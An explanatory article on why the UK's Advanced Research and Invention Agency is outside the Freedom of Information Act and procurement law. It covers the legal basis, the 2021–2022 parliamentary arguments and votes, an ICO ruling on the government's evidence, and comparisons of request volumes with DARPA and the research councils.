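# ARIA's exclusion from freedom-of-information and procurement law: objections and replies

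## What ARIA is, which rules it escapes and which still apply

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds scientific research with a high risk of failure but large potential benefits. Parliament provided for it in the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (the ARIA Act), and it was established in January 2023. Its programmes range from neurotechnology to climate measurement. One of them, Safeguarded AI, develops mathematical methods for assuring that AI systems behave safely.

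Unlike most British public bodies, ARIA is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which gives anyone a right to ask listed public bodies for the information they hold. It is also exempt from procurement law, the rules on how public bodies advertise and award contracts. Other checks still apply, including a yearly audit by the National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's auditor of public spending, and a separate right of access to environmental information. Since 2021 critics and ministers have argued over whether those checks make up for these exemptions.

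### Origins, money and people

ARIA is modelled on the American Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which was founded in 1958 and is now called DARPA, with a D for Defense. ARPA usually gets credit for funding the early internet. Dominic Cummings, an adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, conceived the British version, and the 2019 Conservative manifesto promised it. mySociety (2021), the charity that runs the information-request website WhatDoTheyKnow, noted in February of that year that the Treasury had authorised £800 million for the agency over four years.

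ARIA mainly copied ARPA's way of making decisions. It hires scientists and engineers as programme directors for fixed terms and gives each of them a budget and a good deal of freedom. A director first chooses an "opportunity space" (a neglected field that looks ready for a breakthrough), then designs a programme within it and selects what to fund. The director can later put more money into projects that work and stop those that don't. Section 3 of the ARIA Act supports this approach by allowing ARIA to give particular weight to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. ARIA also pays outside organisations, which it calls activation partners, to help turn the research into companies and products.

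The agency is small, but its spending has grown quickly. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), it had 86 staff and 15 programmes at the end of March 2026. It spent £152.3 million that year, about five times the £30.7 million of the year before. Parliament had approved up to £183.9 million. Research and development took 84% of the spending. Active funding agreements came to £514.1 million, or about £6 million per staff member, not counting the outsourced workers on whom ARIA also relies.

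A sponsoring department funds ARIA and answers for it to Parliament. This was the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy while the Bill was going through, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology from 2023, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade from 2026. ARIA still has a close link to its American model, DARPA. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, previously ran one of DARPA's offices.

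### How the FOI Act works

Section 1 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (the FOI Act) lets anyone request information in writing from a public authority. The requester must give a name, an address for the reply and a description of the information, but not a reason. The authority must then say whether it holds the information and, if it does, provide it, normally within 20 working days. Authorities must also keep a publication scheme, committing them to release certain kinds of information without waiting for a request.

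The most important limits on the right are the exemptions, which allow an authority to withhold particular information. A few are absolute, so the authority can refuse without weighing the public interest. The rest are subject to a public-interest test, under which the authority may withhold the information only if the public interest in maintaining the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and must release it if the two are equal.

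Four exemptions come up repeatedly in the argument about ARIA, and the public-interest test applies to each:

- **Policy formulation (section 35).** This protects information about how ministers and officials develop policy, but only when a government department or the Welsh Government holds it. It can cover a ministry's papers about ARIA. ARIA is not a department and could not use it for its own papers, even if the FOI Act applied to it. It would have to turn to section 36, on harm to the conduct of public affairs.
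- **Commercial interests (section 43).** This covers trade secrets, and anything whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, somebody's commercial interests. The authority's own interests count.
- **Ongoing research (section 22A, added in 2014).** This covers information from a research programme that is continuing towards a published report, if early release would be likely to harm the programme, its participants or the body holding the information. Material from a project that ARIA had abandoned, with no report to come, would probably fall outside it.
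- **National security (section 24).** This applies where national security requires withholding the information. A minister can sign a certificate to that effect, which counts as conclusive evidence unless someone successfully appeals against it.

Section 41 separately exempts information that outsiders supplied in confidence. This exemption is absolute, although in practice the law of confidence involves some weighing of the public interest. It matters here because research funders receive many unpublished ideas from applicants.

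Section 12 also lets an authority refuse a request if answering it would cost more than a set amount. Regulations made in 2004 put that amount at £600 for government departments and £450 for most other bodies, with staff time priced at £25 an hour. If the FOI Act covered ARIA, it could therefore refuse any request that would take more than 18 hours of finding and extracting information. Time spent deciding whether an exemption applies does not count towards the limit. An authority can also refuse vexatious or needlessly repeated requests.

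An authority that relies on an exemption must name it and, unless the reason is obvious, explain why it applies. Someone who disagrees usually asks the authority to review its decision first, and can then complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can order the authority to release the information. Either side can appeal to a tribunal.

A body that relies on an exemption has to justify each refusal to the Information Commissioner, who can see the documents and overrule it. An excluded body such as ARIA has no duty to reply to requests, so there is no refusal for the Commissioner to examine.

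### Left off the list on purpose

Commentators disagree about how ARIA came to be outside the FOI Act. mySociety's *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* described ARIA as "explicitly excluded", one of very few such bodies along with the Royal Household and the security services. In Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025), a former government information lawyer argued instead that ARIA was never added to the schedule of covered bodies, and that because adding a new body is routine, the omission "can only have been deliberate".

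The lawyer's account is the accurate one. The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* does not cover every public body. Under section 3, a body is a public authority only if Schedule 1 lists it, a minister designates it by order, or it is a publicly owned company. As it stood in April 2026, Schedule 1 was long and detailed. It included every parish council in England, the National Audit Office, the Zoos Forum and the Government Hospitality Advisory Committee for the Purchase of Wine. It also included United Kingdom Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, but not ARIA.

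Nor does ARIA come in through its sponsor. The schedule covers "any government department", but ARIA is a statutory corporation, in the words of the official *Explanatory Notes* (2022) to the ARIA Act. Arm's-length bodies of that kind are not part of the department that sponsors them and need their own entry in the list, as the regulator explains in the ICO's *What is the FOI Act and are we covered?*

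The ARIA Act contains no clause that disapplies the FOI Act, and none was needed to exclude ARIA from it. For procurement, by contrast, the drafters wrote an express exclusion into the Scottish public contracts regulations, adding the words "but does not include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency" to the end of the definition of a contracting authority.

But the silence was deliberate. Several other British laws apply to any "public authority within the meaning of the Freedom of Information Act 2000", and Schedule 3 to the ARIA Act amends a number of them, including the Enterprise Act 2016 and the Data Protection Act 2018, to add ARIA by name. These additions would be pointless if ARIA were already a public authority under the FOI Act. Lord Callanan, the minister who took the Bill through the Lords, tabled some of them as amendments. According to the explanation the UK Parliament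 published with those amendments, the aim was to treat ARIA in the other laws as if it were such an authority.

Lord Clement-Jones, Lord Fox and Baroness Chapman of Darlington tabled a one-sentence amendment to the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* that would have made ARIA a public authority and changed Schedule 1 to match. The Act as passed does not include it.

The rule on publicly owned companies complicates ARIA's exclusion from the FOI Act. When the plans for ARIA became public, the WhatDoTheyKnow team argued, as mySociety reported, that the Act covers any body wholly owned by the public sector unless a specific provision exempts it. If that were right for ARIA, leaving it off the Act's list would not have been enough. Section 6 does define "company" to include any body corporate, which ARIA is. But a company counts as publicly owned only if every member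 is a minister, a department, another qualifying public body, or someone acting on behalf of one. ARIA's members are individuals, including its own chief executive and chief finance officer, and under the ARIA Act the agency is not a servant or agent of the Crown. It would be a stretch to say that all of these people act on behalf of a minister or another public body. So section 6 probably doesn't cover ARIA, and the wording of Schedule 3 only makes sense if the drafters thought so too.

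The legal form determines how hard the exclusion would be to undo. Under section 4 of the FOI Act, a minister can add a body to Schedule 1 by order if an enactment created it and ministers appoint at least some of its members. ARIA meets both conditions, so a government could bring it under the FOI Act without a new Act of Parliament.

Section 7 would also allow the order to list ARIA for only some of its information. The Bank of England is listed except for its work on monetary policy and a few other functions, and the BBC is listed except for material it holds for journalism, art or literature. Ministers could in principle include information about ARIA's spending and administration but leave out, say, unpublished research proposals.

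The exclusion covers only ARIA, so people can still request some papers about it from other bodies. Anyone can ask the sponsoring department for its correspondence with ARIA, and the department must answer under the FOI Act, subject to the Act's exemptions. Universities received 38.3% of the research funding that ARIA awarded in 2025–26. British universities that receive public funding are generally subject to freedom-of-information law, so a request to one may turn up a grant agreement or a progress report. Companies received another 21.4%, but most of them are not subject to that law.

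### The checks that remain

The Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (EIR) give a separate right to environmental information, and they apply to ARIA. Both the FOI Act and the EIR create rights that people can use only against "public authorities", as the barrister Isabella Buono notes in *What remains of the public private divide*. The two laws define that term differently. The FOI Act relies largely on the list in its Schedule 1, while the EIR also cover bodies that carry out public administration, whether or not they are listed. Leaving ARIA out of Schedule 1 therefore did not exempt it from the EIR.

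The table sets out the main duties and powers and the source of each.

| Duty or power | Does it bind ARIA? | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Requests under the FOI Act | No | ARIA is absent from Schedule 1 to the FOI Act |
| Requests under the EIR | Yes, for environmental information | EIR, regulations 2(2) and 5 |
| Procurement law | No | Procurement Act 2023, section 2; for Scotland, ARIA Act, Schedule 3, paragraph 17 |
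| NAO audit of the accounts | Yes, every year | ARIA Act, Schedule 1, paragraph 14 |
| NAO value-for-money study (an investigation of how well ARIA used public money) | Yes, if the NAO decides to carry one out | National Audit Act 1983, section 6 |
| Annual report, laid before Parliament | Yes | ARIA Act, Schedule 1, paragraph 15 |
| Select committee inquiries | Yes; committees can call for witnesses and papers | House of Commons standing orders; the ARIA Act has no provision on this |
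| Ministers' requests for information | Yes, except for legally privileged material and disclosures that would breach data protection law | ARIA Act, section 6 |
| Ministers' directions on national security | Yes | ARIA Act, section 5 |
| Ministers' power to dissolve ARIA | Yes, but not before late February 2032, and only if both Houses approve | ARIA Act, sections 8 and 10 |
| Investigation of complaints by the Parliamentary Ombudsman | Yes | ARIA Act, Schedule 3, paragraph 2 |
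| Preservation of public records | Yes | ARIA Act, Schedule 3, paragraph 1 |
| Public sector equality duty | Yes | ARIA Act, Schedule 3, paragraph 6 |
| Data protection law, including people's right to see data about themselves | Yes | Data Protection Act 2018, as amended by ARIA Act, Schedule 3, paragraphs 13–15 |

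## The arguments made while the law was passed, 2021–2022

The public learned of the plan to exclude ARIA from the FOI Act on 17 February 2021, when The Times reported it from a government briefing. The exclusion was supposedly meant to stop rivals of ARIA's applicants from gaining an unfair advantage. Ministers announced ARIA two days later without mentioning the exclusion, as Statewatch noted in *UK* (2021).

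Ministers eventually gave a different official reason. In a statement that mySociety later quoted, they said ARIA would be "a small body with minimal administrative capacity" and that they wanted to spare it the work of processing freedom-of-information requests.

Hardly anyone opposed the agency itself. Labour, the Scottish National Party and the Liberal Democrats all welcomed the Bill in the Commons, and the dispute was over the terms on which ARIA would spend its first £800 million. Both sides usually called the exclusion an "exemption", although it covered the whole agency rather than only particular information.

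### What the science committee had asked for

Dunton (2021) reported in *Cummings’s UK ARPA vision is ‘brand in search of a product’* that the Commons Science and Technology Committee backed the idea of an agency but thought ministers had not worked out what it was for. The committee published its report on the planned agency on 12 February, five days before the story in The Times, so its members were not judging the exclusion.

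According to a June 2021 Lords Library briefing, the committee concluded that the agency had to be free to pursue "novel and contentious activities" without a minister approving each one. If that was impossible inside United Kingdom Research and Innovation (UKRI), the MPs saw merit in a separate body. But they also thought the agency's purpose would be much clearer if it served a "client", such as a government department, and they wanted it to pursue no more than two central missions.

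The government answered on 26 April. It confirmed that ARIA would be separate from UKRI but declined to name a client, saying it wanted ARIA to be able to work with several departments. It also rejected a limit on missions and gave ARIA an "open mission" to benefit society and the economy through technological change. A client and a limit on missions would have given outsiders something to measure ARIA against. Dominic Cummings, who gave evidence to the same committee in March, wanted to go further than separation from UKRI and put the agency beyond ministerial oversight altogether, according to Tooze in *Policy Officer James Tooze reflects on Dominic Cummings’ appearance*.

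None of this justifies keeping the public out, because a research funder can be free of ministers and still answer questions from journalists. Questions from other people arguably matter more when ministers stand back. Baroness Noakes, a Conservative peer who defended the exclusion, accepted this point in the Lords: "Independence is not incompatible with the Freedom of Information Act" (debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 6 Lord Callanan contributions to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*).

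### Public money and the right to ask

The simplest objection was that people who pay for a public body should be able to ask it questions. Ed Miliband, then Labour's business spokesman, said on the day of the announcement that taxpayers needed to know how ARIA was investing their money, the Jersey Evening Post reported. The News Media Association, which represents newspapers, wrote to peers that it could see no justification for the exclusion given the sums ARIA would spend, according to its *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*.

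Baroness Chapman of Darlington made the fullest version of this case for Labour on 22 November 2021, in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2021). She argued that disclosure should be the default and that a government needs a good reason for secrecy. She thought ministers were gradually weakening the FOI Act by leaving out new bodies as they appeared, and that if they disliked the Act they should argue for changing it.

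Katherine Gundersen of the Campaign for Freedom of Information had seen the same pattern months earlier. She pointed to government plans for secrecy at a patient-safety investigator and at a new environmental regulator, in openDemocracy's *Defence research agency must be subject to Freedom of Information*. (ARIA is not in fact a defence agency.)

Ministers mostly replied that ARIA would be scrutinised in other ways. At second reading on 2 November, Parallel Parliament records, Lord Callanan listed the annual report and accounts, the NAO, select committees, and requests to the universities and departments that dealt with ARIA. A framework document, the agreement between a public body and its sponsoring department, would add reporting rules.

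That is a good answer to the charge that nobody would check how ARIA spent its money, but it does not address the claim about a right to ask. In all of these channels except requests to other bodies, an auditor, a minister or a parliamentarian chooses the questions, and a rejected applicant or a reporter with a tip cannot make any of them act.

The framework document, which was part of the substitute, also had not been written yet. Callanan could not show it to peers because ministers had to agree it with ARIA's leaders, whom they were still recruiting. When Chapman proposed that the law require the annual report to include a list of projects, Callanan said the framework document would determine what the report contained.

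His point about universities and departments was hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, objected that people who could not question ARIA would send their requests to the minister's own department, and take up even more time there. Callanan replied that people needed no invitation from him to do that. That was no doubt true, but it did not answer Browne's objection that the exclusion would move some of the work to other public bodies.

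### Sensitive research and the fear of a spotlight

The Campaign for Freedom of Information answered the argument about commercial rivals within two days of the story in The Times, pointing out that the FOI Act already had exemptions for commercial interests and ongoing research. The Information Commissioner's Office later made the same point in a briefing for peers, writing that the Act had safeguards for "legitimate interests". Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, added that the Bill itself let ministers step in on grounds of national security.

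Callanan more or less conceded this. After Lord Broers, an engineer and crossbench peer, raised the protection of sensitive technology, the minister accepted that the Act had exemptions for commercial confidentiality, but replied that "all requests still require processing". The reason given in the original briefing had therefore lasted about nine months, and the remaining argument was the effort of applying the exemptions.

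He could have argued more narrowly that the exemption for ongoing research would probably not cover the many projects ARIA was bound to drop. Even then, the exemptions for commercial interests and for information supplied in confidence might have covered much of the information about those projects.

A better argument came from outside the government. On 14 April 2021, Philip Bond, professor of creativity and innovation at the University of Manchester, told the Public Bill Committee, the MPs examining the Bill in detail, that "opacity is surprisingly effective" (Hansard, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (First sitting)*, 2021). He reasoned that a programme manager at an ARPA-style agency starts with something that looks impossible and has to find evidence that it might not be, and that people who feel watched at that stage tend to retreat to safer projects. He claimed only that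 this argument had "some validity".

James Wilsdon, professor of research policy at the University of Sheffield, disagreed. He knew of no evidence that freedom of information holds back innovation, and did not recall anyone raising the problem when Parliament was creating UKRI in 2017. He said the real barrier to risky research in Britain had been a lack of money. He also thought ARIA needed transparency rules because the Bill gave its leaders so much discretion, which they might use to serve their own interests.

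Chi Onwurah, Labour's science spokeswoman, asked Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, about the supposed trade-off between openness and risk. Mazzucato mostly talked about ARIA's mission instead, but she did say that the problems it worked on should come out of democratic debate, not from experts with pet projects.

Noakes repeated Bond's argument in the Lords and added Tony Blair's. Blair, whose government passed the FOI Act, came to regret it because he thought officials stop speaking frankly when they fear publication. Chapman replied that every prime minister finds the Act a nuisance, and that it exists to shift power towards citizens.

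This was the strongest case for the exclusion, though ministers gave it little emphasis. Callanan made the similar point that people communicate differently when they expect disclosure, but only as his "personal perspective". The obvious objection is that section 36 already allows a public body to withhold material if releasing it would inhibit frank advice or discussion. ARIA could have used it to protect a programme director's doubts about a project. But section 36 is subject to the public-interest test, and nobody can tell a scientist in advance what the result will be. Exclusion provides that certainty. Neither Bond nor Noakes offered evidence on whether it leads scientists to make bolder choices, beyond experience and Blair's regrets.

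### Parish councils and an agency with staff "in the tens"

Maurice Frankel, director of the Campaign for Freedom of Information, said in February that ministers wanted ARIA to be "less accountable to the public than parish councils". By November he had extended the comparison to schools, GPs, dentists, opticians and internal drainage boards, all of which must answer freedom-of-information requests on budgets far smaller than ARIA's.

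Callanan based his reply on staff time rather than money. He said that ARIA would employ staff "in the tens" and that he did not want experts hired for their ideas to spend their time on information requests. mySociety found this unconvincing, arguing that a well-funded agency could hire one person to handle them.

ARIA's small staff can't justify the exclusion on its own, because the FOI Act also covers parish councils, many of which have only one part-time clerk. The reply therefore depends on Callanan's prediction that ARIA would attract a "disproportionate" number of requests for its size.

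Critics cited figures against that prediction. Miliband had told the Commons that DARPA received 47 requests in a year, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that individual British research councils had averaged about the same. Callanan dismissed the American comparison because requesters there may have to pay a fee. When Clement-Jones asked why ARIA would be inundated when research councils were not, Callanan answered, "Because it is a fairly new and exciting agency doing new things," and said that the two of them would have to disagree.

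Ottoline Leyser, UKRI's chief executive, had told the Public Bill Committee that UKRI received about 30 freedom-of-information requests a month and had a team to handle them. She was happy to do it, and described the burden as something to weigh against the benefits of openness about public money. UKRI had a budget of about £8 billion a year and ARIA was to have about £200 million, a fortieth as much. If requests followed budgets, ARIA would receive about nine a year. It might well receive more, since a new agency associated with Cummings was bound to attract curiosity, but even five times as many would be fewer than one a week.

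Stansgate suggested that ministers test the prediction by including ARIA now and providing for a later review in case requests caused serious difficulty. Callanan rejected the amendments without taking up the suggestion. The government relied most on its reply about burden, although that was the least supported of its replies.

### Whether requests do any good

Callanan also attacked the FOI Act itself, calling it "a truly malign piece of legislation" in Grand Committee. He said that little of what it revealed ever troubled a government and that, in his experience, the embarrassing material came out through the routine publication of contracts. mySociety replied that an information request had set off the scandal over Owen Paterson, the Conservative MP who resigned that month after lobbying for companies that paid him. The charity added that Callanan would have had little reason to exempt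 ARIA from the Act if it were as useless as he believed.

John Womersley, who had run the Science and Technology Facilities Council, a research council that is now part of UKRI, made a more careful version of the sceptical case. He regarded freedom of information as "more of an operational issue than a tenet of faith", and as a poor tool for judging research funding. He argued that boards, auditors and Parliament exist to catch bad spending decisions, while requests tend to uncover personnel disputes, legal settlements or severance packages, usually because an insider has tipped somebody off. Without a tip, he thought, requesters search speculatively. He gave the example of a request about how much the staff of one research council had charged to expenses at the Burger King in Swindon.

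He also worried about failure, which he expected to be common at ARIA. He thought the civil service punishes failure more than it rewards success, and he doubted that the British press could resist misleading stories about research that had gone wrong.

Womersley's experience carries some weight, since he had dealt with requests at a research funder and most of the people in the debate had not. But his account also supports the case against the exclusion. He describes the FOI Act as exposing matters that have passed an organisation's internal controls and that its managers would prefer to keep quiet. If he is right, an annual audit is a weak substitute for the Act. Womersley himself narrowly opposed the exclusion: "A blanket exemption just looks bad."

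### Mistrust

A large part of the critics' case was that the FOI exemption would look bad. Tom Brake, a former Liberal Democrat MP who ran the campaign group Unlock Democracy, suspected that ministers wanted to avoid embarrassment when a "high risk, no reward" project failed. He wrote to the Information Commissioner's Office to ask whether it would speak out. By November the Office had told peers that if the FOI Act did not apply to the agency, there would be "a lack of transparency, accountability, trust and confidence in ARIA". Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, said that a minister who wanted to create suspicion about the agency could do so by exempting it from the Act.

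Stansgate argued that openness was in ARIA's own interest, because an agency that is allowed to fail needs public patience, and people are less patient with failures they think someone has hidden. Chapman added at report stage that ARIA's activities would become known anyway, but "in a less controlled manner" (quoted in the News Media Association's *Peers Warn Excluding ARIA From FOI Will Damage Public Trust*).

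Callanan agreed that ARIA needed public trust. He expected it to have "a culture of transparency", and thought it would have its own reasons to be open, as a new body that needed to attract collaborators. That is plausible, but it leaves ARIA to decide what to be open about. Womersley, who also wanted openness, advised ARIA to explain its first projects, how it had chosen them and how risky they were, and to protect whistleblowers on its staff.

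The critics were also forecasting, and they had little hard evidence that exclusion would reduce public support for ARIA. They could point to the dispute itself. Before the agency had any employees, the Labour MP John McDonnell warned that the exclusion could hide corruption and waste, and Onwurah called ARIA a possible "side-door to sleaze in science". Both were political opponents of the government, so their suspicions are weak evidence of what the wider public thought.

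### The votes

Opponents tried four times to bring ARIA under the FOI Act.

| Date | Stage | Amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2021 | Commons, Public Bill Committee | 22 (Labour) | 5 | 9 |
| 7 June 2021 | Commons, report stage | 14 (Labour), which also covered procurement | 263 | 364 |
| 22 November 2021 | Lords, Grand Committee | 24 (Chapman), 32A (Stansgate) and 39 (Clement-Jones) | No vote | No vote |
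| 14 December 2021 | Lords, report stage | 6 (Clement-Jones) | 126 | 134 |

MPs rejected three amendments on 7 June, two of them about climate change, each by 364 votes to 263, which suggests that party loyalty decided all three. According to the Lords Library briefing from UK Parliament, Amanda Solloway, the science minister, gave two reasons for resisting Labour's amendment on information requests and procurement. Both concerned how ARIA would award contracts. At second reading in March, however, she had defended the exclusion from the FOI Act directly, pointing to the annual report and to the other public bodies that would still have to answer requests.

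The Lords came much closer to making ARIA subject to the FOI Act. The News Media Association and the Campaign for Freedom of Information had lobbied peers since June, and by December the critics had separated freedom of information from procurement, so Clement-Jones could ask for a vote on the FOI Act alone. His amendment lost by eight votes and would have passed if five peers had switched sides, although the government could still have asked its large Commons majority to remove it.

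The vote largely followed party lines, according to the division list from UK Parliament. All 115 Conservatives who voted opposed the amendment, while all 64 Labour peers and 48 Liberal Democrats who voted supported it. Westminster Brief's *ARIA* reports that Clement-Jones reminded a Labour minister in 2025 that Labour's front bench had voted for it. Crossbenchers, who follow no party whip, split 11 to 8 against, with Broers among the 11. The eight in favour included Lord Morse, who had run the National Audit Office until 2019. Ministers were citing that office's audits as a reason why ARIA did not need the FOI Act, but Morse evidently did not think them enough.

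The Bill became law in February 2022 with the exclusion intact. mySociety said it would still list ARIA on WhatDoTheyKnow so that people could send it questions, and hoped the agency would choose to answer them.

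## How strong is the evidence that information requests would burden ARIA?

Lord Callanan expected ARIA to attract a "disproportionate" number of requests for its size, but he gave no estimate when peers pressed him. The figures in this argument come from campaigners, who counted the requests that similar bodies had received, and from a Labour minister, who told the Lords in 2025 how many hours ARIA had spent on requests for environmental information. Neither figure suggests a heavy burden on ARIA as a whole. Both are rough, though, and a small agency has some grounds for concern that would not show up in an average or a total of hours.

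### The papers behind the decision

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which sponsored ARIA at the time, said it had evidence. Replying to an earlier information request from the news site openDemocracy, it wrote that private discussion had let the government reach a "considered and evidence-informed position" on the exclusion. On 24 May 2021, Jenna Corderoy, the reporter whom openDemocracy's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) credits with the case, asked the department for copies of all the evidence.

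BEIS refused on 21 June, and again on 9 September after an internal review. It relied on section 35 of the FOI Act, the exemption for policy formulation, and said it needed a "safe space" to debate a live issue. According to openDemocracy's *Labour calls on government to come clean in secrecy row*, the department would not confirm that any evidence existed. Ed Miliband called on Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, to publish the evidence immediately. Tom Brake of Unlock Democracy thought the department was most likely reluctant because it had no logic to publish. BEIS also defended secrecy as a way to "empower exceptional people to focus solely on funding ground-breaking research".

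Corderoy complained to the Information Commissioner on 8 December 2021, six days before the Lords rejected Lord Clement-Jones's amendment by eight votes. The ruling came on 29 April 2022, two months after the Bill became law. (openDemocracy's annual report puts it in July, but the notice itself carries the April date.)

In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2022), the Commissioner accepted that section 35 applied. To rely on this exemption, a department only has to show that the information relates to making policy, not that releasing it would do harm. Ministers were still making this policy in May 2021, because the Bill had not yet reached its report stage in the Commons. The Commissioner considered that policy formulation can continue until a Bill receives royal assent.

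BEIS and the Commissioner then disagreed about what counted as evidence. The department had found relevant material in three documents that also dealt with other subjects. The Commissioner read them and decided that some passages BEIS had ruled out of scope also answered the request. BEIS objected that evidence meant factual or reported information that had formally informed the decision, "as opposed to commentary surrounding the decision". The Commissioner replied that the extra passages were evidence for the same reasons as the passages BEIS had already accepted. If so, the accepted passages may also have been close to commentary, and so not very rigorous.

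The remaining issue was the public-interest test. BEIS argued that releasing the papers during the Bill's passage would have inhibited frank discussion, and that the public interest in scrutiny would largely be satisfied because Parliament and the press would debate the exclusion publicly. The second argument is close to circular, because peers debated the exclusion at length and voted on it without the evidence that BEIS was withholding. The Commissioner thought disclosure would have helped that debate.

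The Commissioner gave some weight to the need for a safe space, but noted that the government had already announced the exclusion in March 2021, two months before the request. He doubted that disclosure would make officials less candid, partly because some of the material was already public and partly because he expected ministers and advisers to be "robust in their positions". In favour of disclosure, he cited the large sums of money involved, how rare such an exclusion was, and the fact that the policy would restrict scrutiny of a public body. He also found "an apparent contradiction" in modelling ARIA on DARPA while exempting it from freedom-of-information law, which DARPA has to follow.

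He therefore ordered BEIS to release the material within 35 days, but allowed it to remove one name. *Looking Behind the Curtain* (5 Essex Chambers, 2022) describes the decision as useful guidance on section 35. The decision shows that the public-interest test does not automatically favour withholding material about a live policy.

The department released the papers as required. openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) reported this the week ministers announced ARIA's first chief executive and chair, and quoted experts who said the papers "confirm how weak the government's case is". openDemocracy had fought for the papers and chose whom to ask about them, so its experts' verdict deserves somewhat less weight. The Commissioner's office was not neutral either, since it had lobbied peers against the exclusion. Elizabeth Denham, the previous Commissioner, had called the proposal "really harmful" because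 of the message it sent to everyone in BEIS.

But whatever one thinks of the policy, the Commissioner found that the evidence was limited in amount and that some of it was already public. All of it dated from before Kwarteng became business secretary in January 2021, so officials had written it before campaigners produced any counts of requests to similar bodies. That makes it a weak basis for predicting that ARIA would receive a large number of requests. Callanan also did not draw on it when Clement-Jones pressed him in November 2021.

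The released material is only part of the record of the decision. In a linked ruling of the same day, *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy* (2022), the ICO let BEIS withhold other information about ARIA under section 35. In November 2022 the ICO also let BEIS withhold emails and instant messages about the exclusion that ministers and their private offices had sent or received. Ministers may have had better reasons in private, but if so, they chose not to use them in public, even when the vote in the Lords was close.

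### DARPA and the research councils

The US Freedom of Information Act covers DARPA, and the Commissioner wrote that DARPA had "always" been subject to such legislation. This is true of the agency under its present name, which it first took in 1972. But the agency started work as ARPA in 1958, and the Act took effect only in 1967, so the founders whom ARIA's supporters cite worked without it for nine years.

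Much of what made the agency famous came afterwards. The first link of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, dates from 1969. Regina Dugan, who ran DARPA from 2009 to 2012, told MPs that it made its pivotal investments in mRNA vaccines while she was director. A right to request information is therefore compatible with a successful ARPA-style agency, though it is harder to tell whether DARPA would have done even better without one.

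Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, gave evidence to the Public Bill Committee on 14 April 2021 (Hansard, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting)*, 2021). The MP Chi Onwurah quoted Dominic Cummings's wish for "extreme freedom" and asked whether complying with freedom-of-information and procurement rules reduced DARPA's freedom. Highnam answered that DARPA works within a number of laws and regulations, has some special powers that let it move a little faster, and has had 63 years of results "with oversight at all times".

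Onwurah took the session as support for oversight as, in her words, "an enabler rather than a burden", but Highnam did not go that far. As DARPA's deputy director, he had an opening to name freedom of information as a problem, but his answer never mentioned information requests, either as a problem or as a benefit. A serving American official was also unlikely to complain about American law to a foreign parliament, so his testimony is weak evidence for either side.

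The counts of requests are more useful. Lord Browne of Ladyton read out several in the Lords Grand Committee, using data from the Campaign for Freedom of Information, as Hansard records. The table also includes the figure Ottoline Leyser gave MPs for UKRI.

| Body | Period | Requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 2009–2019 | 47 on average |
| Six British research councils | 2017–18 | 48 each on average |
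| UKRI, which absorbed the councils | 2021 | About 360 |
| Home Office | 2019 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Ministry of Justice | 2019 | Nearly 5,000 |

UKRI has nine constituent councils, so Leyser's figure comes to about 40 requests for each. That is roughly in line with Browne's counts, which come from a different source. A public research funder with one field or mission seems to receive about one request a week. The News Media Association reported that Maurice Frankel of the Campaign for Freedom of Information called DARPA's total "trivial" and said that ARIA could not regard such a volume as a burden.

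Browne also suggested that ministers expected worse because they run departments that receive thousands of requests and assume that every public body has the same experience. Callanan's speech rather supports him, since it drew on experience of government departments, not of a research funder. To explain the burden, Callanan described the bundles of documents that crossed his desk at BEIS and guessed that "many hundreds of civil servants" across government did nothing but answer requests, according to UK Parliament.

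Callanan objected that American requesters may have to pay a fee. Clement-Jones replied at report stage that the news media and educational requesters, whom he called the main users, are not charged, and that in practice only commercial requesters pay, as the News Media Association reported. The research councils normally charged nothing for requests and still received about as many as DARPA, so fees probably do not explain DARPA's low number.

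Lord Vallance of Balham, Labour's science minister, gave a different reply in 2025. He said that DARPA is "a much larger organisation", and that America's ARPA-style agencies together probably have close to 1,000 people. A larger organisation can absorb requests more easily, but the number of requests is so small that the difference in size doesn't justify the forecast that they would burden ARIA.

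If all 1,000 people worked at DARPA, an assumption generous to Vallance, its 47 requests would come to one for every 21 people. At that rate, an agency with 53 staff would receive two or three a year. If ARIA received 47 instead, it would get about 19 times as many per head as DARPA. Callanan would then have been right that the number was disproportionate to ARIA's size, but ARIA would still receive less than one request a week.

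Browne's figure of 47 is the number of requests about DARPA that people sent to the US Department of Defense. If the department's staff handled much of the processing, DARPA's scientists may hardly have noticed, whereas ARIA would be legally responsible for its own replies. This objection weakens the American comparison more than the difference in headcount does, but it does not affect the British one, because each research council was itself a public authority before UKRI absorbed it.

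The remaining objection is that ARIA would interest journalists more than a research council does, because of its link to Cummings and its willingness to fund projects that may look foolish. According to Hansard, George Freeman, a Conservative science minister, told MPs that he did not want ARIA's very small staff "tied up answering 101—often spurious—freedom of information requests" from the media. He conceded in the same answer that bringing ARIA under the Act might reassure the public. Freeman presumably meant 101 as a figure of speech, but as a yearly forecast it would mean about two requests a week, more than double the average for a research council.

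### Labour's answer in July 2025

Labour supported Clement-Jones's amendment in the Lords in 2021. On 8 July 2025, a year after Labour won power, he asked whether the government would now bring ARIA under the FOI Act. Vallance, who had sat on ARIA's board before becoming a minister, said it had "no plans" to do so (Hansard, 2025).

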